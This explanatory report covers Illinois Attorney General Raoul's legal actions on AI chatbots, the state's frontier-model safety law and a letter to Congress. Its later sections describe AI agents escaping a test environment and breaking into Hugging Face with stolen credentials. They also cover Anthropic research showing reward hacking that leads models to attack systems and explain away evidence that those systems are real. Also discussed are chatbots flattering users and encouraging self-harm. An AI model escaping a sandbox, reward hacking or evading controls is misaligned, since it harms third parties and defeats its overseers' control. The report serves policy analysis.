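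In *Attorney General Raoul Demands Action from xAI over Grok's Creation of Nonconsensual* (Illinois Attorney General, 2026), Raoul said the content "causes real harm to women and children" and may in some cases break the law. His office pointed to the 2024 Illinois law on AI-made CSAM, which he had initiated, but did not claim that he had led the letter.

This letter is the strongest of the three for Illinois, because that law would make it a crime to create some of the images the letter describes. Prosecutors would still have to prove what xAI knew, which the letter may have made easier for any images Grok produced afterward.

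### Legal objections

Companies could argue that a chatbot's words are free speech. Character Technologies made this argument in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit by the mother of the 14-year-old who died in Florida. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case proceed and said she was not ready, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any appeals court ruled on the question.

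The free speech defense would work better against some of the states' demands than others. The First Amendment does not protect false advertising, so a state can penalize a company for telling parents that a dangerous app is safe. A state would have much more difficulty punishing a company simply because its chatbot told an adult something false. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court refused to treat false statements as unprotected merely because they are false, so the coalition's broad definition of delusional output would weaken its case in court.

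Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for users' posts, is a less promising defense. A chatbot's reply is new text from the company's own model, and the statute's sponsors, Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, have said that it was not meant to cover such output. But users write the prompts, and Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* explains that they can also create characters on Character.AI and publish them for others. The company might therefore have a reasonable defense when a harmful reply closely follows instructions that another user wrote.

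The hardest thing to prove is that a chatbot caused a death. People who kill themselves have often been struggling for other reasons, and a company can argue that they would have killed themselves anyway. In the Connecticut murder-suicide, for example, the mother's family has sued OpenAI, and Inside Investigator quotes the family's claim that ChatGPT agreed with the son's belief that people were trying to assassinate him. Even if transcripts confirm this, the family has to show that he would not have killed her without the chatbot's encouragement.

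A state has an easier task because the Illinois Consumer Fraud Act requires it to prove deception but not harm. The deaths would still help show that the danger was real and that the company had reason to disclose it. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* (2026) reports lawyers' view that existing law does not squarely cover emerging technology like chatbots. That seems right about a duty to test or audit models, but existing law does seem to cover lying about safety.

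Finally, companies can ignore a letter if they don't expect a state to sue. Gizmodo's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Others Receive Warning Letter from Dozens of State Attorneys General* gives a discouraging example. In 2017, 37 attorneys general warned health insurers about fueling the opioid crisis, but West Virginia did not sue UnitedHealth over apparently related issues until December 2025. If states took eight years to follow up on chatbots, they would repeat the delay that Raoul's coalition had regretted in August.

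### The lawsuits by other states

Other states moved much faster this time. On January 8, 2026, Kentucky sued Character Technologies and its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, according to the Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint*. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) called it the first state case over chatbot harm. Kentucky had signed the December letter, but it sued eight days before the letter's deadline and was probably preparing the case before the letter went out.

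Kentucky accuses the company of telling parents that the app was safe for minors while not disclosing that its chatbots could tell children the chatbots were real. According to the complaint, one child said more than 50 times that she wanted to commit suicide, and the company neither told her parents nor tried to connect her with help. The state wants a court order, civil penalties and the company's profits. As Bloomberg Government observes, other states could adapt these claims to their own consumer protection laws. Illinois could do so fairly easily under its Consumer Fraud Act.

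On June 1, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Gold reports in *Florida sues OpenAI, alleging it's unsafe for children* that the state is suing both the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for deceptive trade practices, negligence and product liability. Florida treats ChatGPT as a defective product, according to The Next Web (2026). This may help the state avoid free speech and Section 230 defenses, because it targets the product's design more than any particular reply.

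Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) lists them as Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Illinois is not among them. The states allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT overly agreeable to win users' trust, that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and encouraged self-harm, and that the company misled the public about these risks. The December letter, which five of the eight had signed, made largely the same argument. Some of the states also want to restrict the development of self-improving AI until developers can show that it is aligned with human values, which goes well beyond ordinary consumer protection.

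OpenAI replied that it has age-specific protections that many competitors lack, and that states should make rules for the whole industry. In August it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger safeguards and parental controls (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). According to the same article, all the states except Arizona have Republican attorneys general, and the group is far smaller than the 42 who sued Meta in 2023. The letters had much broader bipartisan support than the lawsuits.

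### Illinois's own investigation

As of early December 2026, Illinois does not appear to have sued any chatbot maker, but it may be investigating OpenAI. In June, a coalition of 42 attorneys general subpoenaed the company for records on minors, sycophancy, advertising and other subjects, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI hit with sweeping probe from massive coalition of 42 US state*. ABA Journal's *State attorneys general open investigation into OpenAI, company says* names New York and Colorado among the leaders. A coalition that large could easily include Illinois, but the state's membership is unconfirmed. A dozen attorneys general had not answered questions from the Associated Press when it reported on the investigation.

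Raoul's office sent warning letters and has confirmed that it also investigated Character.AI. Illinois was one of several states that began investigating the company after the 2024 wrongful death lawsuit over the Florida teenager, and they found potential violations of consumer protection and privacy law, according to *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (Illinois Attorney General, 2026). Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, before Illinois had brought a case. States can generally still sue a bankrupt company to stop illegal conduct, but they must compete with other creditors for any money.

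The dispute has since moved to bankruptcy court. On November 23, Raoul and 41 other attorneys general objected to the company's plan to auction its app and the private chats of more than 21 million U.S. accounts, including over 2.1 million registered to minors. Users had discussed suicidal thoughts and eating disorders, sometimes with characters posing as therapists. "AI development must be undertaken in a responsible manner", Raoul said in *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (Illinois Attorney General, 2026). The coalition asked the court to exclude children's chats from any sale and argued that the chatbot service itself appeared to violate state laws on unfair and deceptive practices.

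The objection to the sale of chats avoids most of the difficulties with the earlier warnings, because the states can argue that Character.AI is breaking a promise without proving that a chatbot caused a suicide or that its replies fall outside the First Amendment. The company had told users that it did not sell their personal information for money, and then put their conversations up for sale.

Giella reports that the court appointed an ombudsman to review the sale's effect on privacy after the coalition of states pressed for one. But the auction went ahead, and Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won Character.AI's app, models and user accounts for $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). A court hearing is due in December. The states have also warned that Character.AI's limits on chats with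 minors are voluntary, so a new owner could remove them.

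## New enforcement powers and a call for federal regulation, 2026

Raoul's warnings to chatbot companies relied on general consumer protection law. In July 2026, Illinois gave his office its first powers specifically over developers of the most advanced AI models. In August he announced a settlement with Meta over children's use of social media, and in September he joined a letter asking Congress to regulate AI immediately.

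### The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act

On July 6 Governor Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Senate Bill 315, now Public Act 104-0538). The law mainly covers disasters, such as an attack with a biological weapon or a model that escapes its developer's control.

The Act covers companies that train a "frontier model", a general-purpose model that takes more than 10^26 computing operations to train, counting later rounds of training. All of them must publish basic facts about each new model and report critical safety incidents. Most other duties fall only on large frontier developers, those that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. The attorney general can seek penalties only against these large developers. A smaller company would still have to report a critical safety incident, but Raoul could not seek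 a penalty under the Act if it failed to do so.

The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires large frontier developers to file a yearly disclosure statement with the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, naming their main owners and contacts, and to pay a share of the cost of administering the law. It also requires incident reporting, protects whistleblowers and bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

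Two stricter duties begin in 2028. Large frontier developers must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they look for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks and protect unreleased models from theft. They must also hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance.

A developer has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the agency and the attorney general, starting when it knows enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The public cannot obtain these reports through records requests, but the agency will send the governor and lawmakers anonymized information every year, starting by January 2029.

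Illinois is the first state to require annual outside audits, according to *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026). TechNet, an industry group, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, an advocacy group that helped shape the bill, argued that a company could follow its own framework, pass the audit and still release a risky model. Wisor's criticism fits the text better, because the auditor has to judge whether the company complied with the law and its framework, not whether a model is safe to release. TechNet's objection does apply to one part of the audit, a "detailed assessment" of internal controls for which the Act sets no specific standard.

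Only the attorney general can sue for the main penalties, which reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Private citizens cannot sue under the Act. For a company that barely meets the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, so the money alone is unlikely to deter the biggest developers. The more important change may be that Raoul can sue over a missing report or audit, whereas the Consumer Fraud Act requires him to prove a deceptive or unfair practice. A company also breaks the law if it fails to follow its own framework, which makes its safety promises enforceable but gives it a reason to keep them vague. The agency can separately charge $1,000 a day for a missing or false disclosure statement.

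Section 17 lets a developer comply by meeting an equivalent federal standard. The agency, consulting the attorney general, decides which federal laws, regulations or guidance documents qualify. The federal rules on incident reporting and outside audits must be about as strict as the Illinois ones, or stricter, though the reports need not go to Illinois. A developer that chooses this route but falls short of the federal standard violates the Illinois Act, so Raoul could still sue.

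This arrangement is much better for the state than preemption, because Illinois decides what counts as equivalent. The draft federal bill of June 2026 would probably not have counted, because it gave developers 15 days to report an incident. But Section 17 can't stop Congress from preempting the Illinois law outright.

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, which passed the House unanimously and the Senate with five votes against, all from Republicans. Dougherty quotes the governor and both sponsors at the signing, but not Raoul. Raoul came closest to endorsing the law by signing the September letter to Congress, which cites it and asks Congress to leave state AI laws in place.

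### Who enforces the other Illinois AI laws

Other agencies are mainly responsible for some of the state's AI rules. The licensing department has that role for the ban on AI therapy, and the Department of Human Rights handles complaints under the law on AI in hiring, though the attorney general can sue over a pattern of discrimination. The Children's Social Media Safety Act, which takes effect in 2028, will bar platforms from using minors' data to choose what they see. Raoul's office will likely enforce it, with penalties of up to $2,500 per child, or $7,500 if the violation is intentional. It is unconfirmed whether SB 317, a bill on disclosure by customer-service chatbots, became law. Even without it, the Consumer Fraud Act could apply to a business that passes off a chatbot as a person, if the difference would matter to a customer's decision.

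### The Meta settlement

Raoul's largest result against a technology company involved social media, an older kind of product than AI. In October 2023, he and a bipartisan coalition sued Meta, alleging that it had designed Instagram and Facebook to be addictive, misled parents about the harm to children, and collected data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. On August 26, 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Bipartisan Settlement with Meta* (2026).

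Illinois would receive up to $768 million over ten years for youth mental health and online safety programs. But Meisel (2026) explains in *Illinois to receive up to $768M in Meta settlement* that Meta will hold back 30% of the total unless TikTok and YouTube pay about $5.3 billion each and accept limits of their own. If that condition affects all the states equally, about $230 million of Illinois's share depends on two companies outside the deal.

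The settlement limits teenagers to two hours a day on Instagram and Facebook combined, with pauses during that time, and blocks their feeds from midnight to 6 a.m. Meta must also check ages more reliably, hide "like" counts from teenagers and turn off filters that mimic cosmetic surgery. An independent auditor will review the changes for five years. The agreement needed a court's approval when Raoul announced it, and whether a court has since approved it is unconfirmed.

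Raoul called the settlement "a monumental victory for online safety" and said his office had helped lead the case to resolution. The office says it helped prepare the case for trial and negotiate the terms. Illinois was not one of the four states in the federal trial that the settlement cut short, according to Meisel.

The social media case against Meta gives attorneys general a useful model for chatbot cases. They accused Meta of building a product that kept children hooked and then hiding the danger. They could make much the same complaint against a company whose chatbot flatters lonely teenagers to keep them talking. Like Florida's product defect claims against OpenAI, a case about the company's own design would be less vulnerable to free speech and Section 230 defenses. Raoul's office makes the connection itself by listing all three of its letters to AI companies in its announcement.

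The remedies may be harder to copy for chatbots. An auditor can easily check whether Instagram locks a teenager out after two hours, but it is much harder to establish that a chatbot will never encourage self-harm. The Meta case also followed a two-year investigation and took nearly three more years, and a settlement leaves no ruling that would bind a chatbot company.

Raoul also sued TikTok in 2024, alleging that it used harmful practices on children and deceived the public about the dangers. The money Meta is withholding gives Illinois another reason to seek a settlement in that case.

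### The September letter to Congress

On September 24, 2026, Raoul and 25 other attorneys general announced a letter asking congressional leaders to regulate AI. New York's Letitia James led the effort, according to *Connecticut and Other States Urge Congress to Regulate AI* (Connecticut Daily Intel, 2026). Raoul's office calls the coalition bipartisan, but the only Republican named in the article is Gentner Drummond of Oklahoma. More Republicans had shown concern about the incidents in August, when 15 Republican attorneys general, including Drummond, demanded that OpenAI preserve its records and halt certain cybersecurity tests.

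The main incident involved AI agents, models that can use software and carry out long tasks on their own. On July 16 Hugging Face, an online library of AI models and data, disclosed that an unknown party's agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible, as reported in The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The agents had escaped a testing environment and used stolen credentials.

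OpenAI learned of the breach a week after it happened, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). A monitoring tool had flagged suspicious activity by its agents earlier, on June 27, but staff decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The coalition wrote that Anthropic and Meta later acknowledged that their agents had also acted unlawfully on the open internet.

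The Illinois Attorney General's release lists five things that any federal system must include:

- federal oversight of safety testing, led by experts;
- government-led responses to incidents, with public findings;
- safety leaders who can make critical decisions free of pressure for profit;
- international cooperation to pace AI and prevent "harmful superintelligence", meaning dangerous AI far more capable than people;
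- no preemption of state laws, and full authority for state officials to enforce the federal rules.

The demand for public findings goes further than the Illinois Act, which keeps incident reports confidential. The coalition has a good reason, since other developers can't fix a weakness they never hear about. But a detailed report could also help an attacker.

The call to pace AI is the most ambitious position Raoul has endorsed on the technology, well beyond the study and safeguards he asked for in 2023. His own statement in September was more cautious than the letter. He said people need to "cautiously adapt to a world with artificial intelligence" and that legislation must protect infrastructure and national security. He didn't mention superintelligence or an international agreement, so his signature shows that he accepted the idea but doesn't show that he considers it a priority.

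The coalition's attorneys general wrote that they were already working to hold AI companies "accountable under existing state laws", as quoted in ABC News' *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI* (2026). They did not present federal regulation as a replacement for state action.

### Did training cause the incidents?

Raoul's office says the agents' behavior is "a direct result" of training. In its release, the office blames reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for achieving goals and penalizes failure. The coalition argues that this teaches models to take reckless measures to finish a task.

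Anthropic's research partly supports this. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed tasks that it could cheat on to earn a reward, then put it in a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic reported in September that this model carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of the eight production models tested did so in any run. The result shows that bad training can produce this kind of behavior.

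But the September assessment does not support the claim that training directly caused every incident. It covered four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error left them connected. The company found two faults in the models' behavior: they explained away evidence that the systems were real, and they were willing to cause harm to finish the exercise.

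Anthropic looked through its training for the source of the biased reasoning and found no single root cause. The bias did not become more common during training, which suggests that the tasks did not directly reward it. The company suspects that learned cheating is the main reason some models try to escape test environments more often than others. It also believes the four incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as planned.

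Reinforcement learning can also be part of the solution. Adding training tasks designed to teach better behavior reduced biased reasoning. In a simulated hacking exercise with no permitted solution, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for the newer Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates probably overstate the danger in ordinary use, because the test was designed to provoke such behavior. Still, they make it hard to blame reinforcement learning itself, and suggest that the choice of which behavior to reward matters a great deal.

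Anthropic was assessing its own models, and its results can't establish what caused OpenAI's incident. It has arranged for METR, an independent research group, to investigate the four cases. The more troubling finding for Congress may be that Anthropic's pre-release tests gave no warning of misbehavior this severe. The coalition's first demand is federal oversight of testing, which will help only if the tests improve.

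### Two cases under the Illinois definitions

The Illinois Act was not in force when OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face, but the case helps show what the law would cover. The table applies the Act's four kinds of critical safety incident to that case and to a chatbot that harms a single child, the subject of most of Raoul's AI work. It assumes that both cases involve a frontier model, and it reflects one reading of the Act, which no court has interpreted.

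| Critical safety incident | Hugging Face intrusion | Chatbot's harm to one child |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (its learned numbers), causing death or injury | No known injury | No access to weights |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that comes true | Damage apparently far too small | Too few victims |
| Loss of control of a model, causing death or injury | No known injury | Probably not |
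| A model deceives its developer to defeat controls, showing a materially higher catastrophic risk | Arguable | No |

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as damage. The model must also be giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The Hugging Face intrusion meets the second of these conditions and probably the third, but the known damage was far below the threshold.

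The intrusion could still be evidence of a catastrophic risk. If agents can break into one company unsupervised, a developer should consider whether they could do the same to a hospital or power grid. From 2028, the developer's framework would have to address risks from models that get around oversight inside the company. The developer would also have to send the state regular summaries of its assessments of those risks.

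The fourth kind of incident is the hardest to rule out. The agents escaped OpenAI's controls, but the Act requires them to have used "deceptive techniques" against the developer itself, and stealing another company's credentials may not qualify. The Act also excludes behavior in an evaluation "designed to elicit" it, but that exclusion may not apply, because a test of hacking skill does not necessarily test whether a model will deceive its developer. On the known facts, OpenAI probably would not have had to file a report, although a cautious company might file one anyway.

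Even if the intrusion qualified as a critical safety incident, OpenAI would not have broken the 72-hour rule merely by being unaware of it for a week, because the 72 hours begin only when the developer has enough information to believe that such an incident has occurred. The June alert would have started that period only if it gave OpenAI reason to believe this. The rule therefore gives a company with poor monitoring more time than one that notices a problem immediately.

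Other laws fit the intrusion better. Computer crime statutes prohibit unauthorized access, but proving what OpenAI's staff knew would again be difficult, and Hugging Face's chief executive has said he believes there was no malicious intent. Hugging Face could sue for negligence. Raoul could use the Consumer Fraud Act if OpenAI misled Illinois customers about the safety of its products, since the new Act leaves other legal duties in place.

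The child's case has too few victims to count as a catastrophic risk, and encouraging self-harm is not among the listed types of conduct. The only category that might cover it is "loss of control", which the Act does not define and which requires only one death or injury. A lawyer could argue that a company has lost control of a chatbot that does not follow its safety instructions. But a company that can still correct the chatbot or shut it down has not lost control in the ordinary sense. The family could sue for negligence or a defective product, and Raoul would again have to rely on the Consumer Fraud Act.
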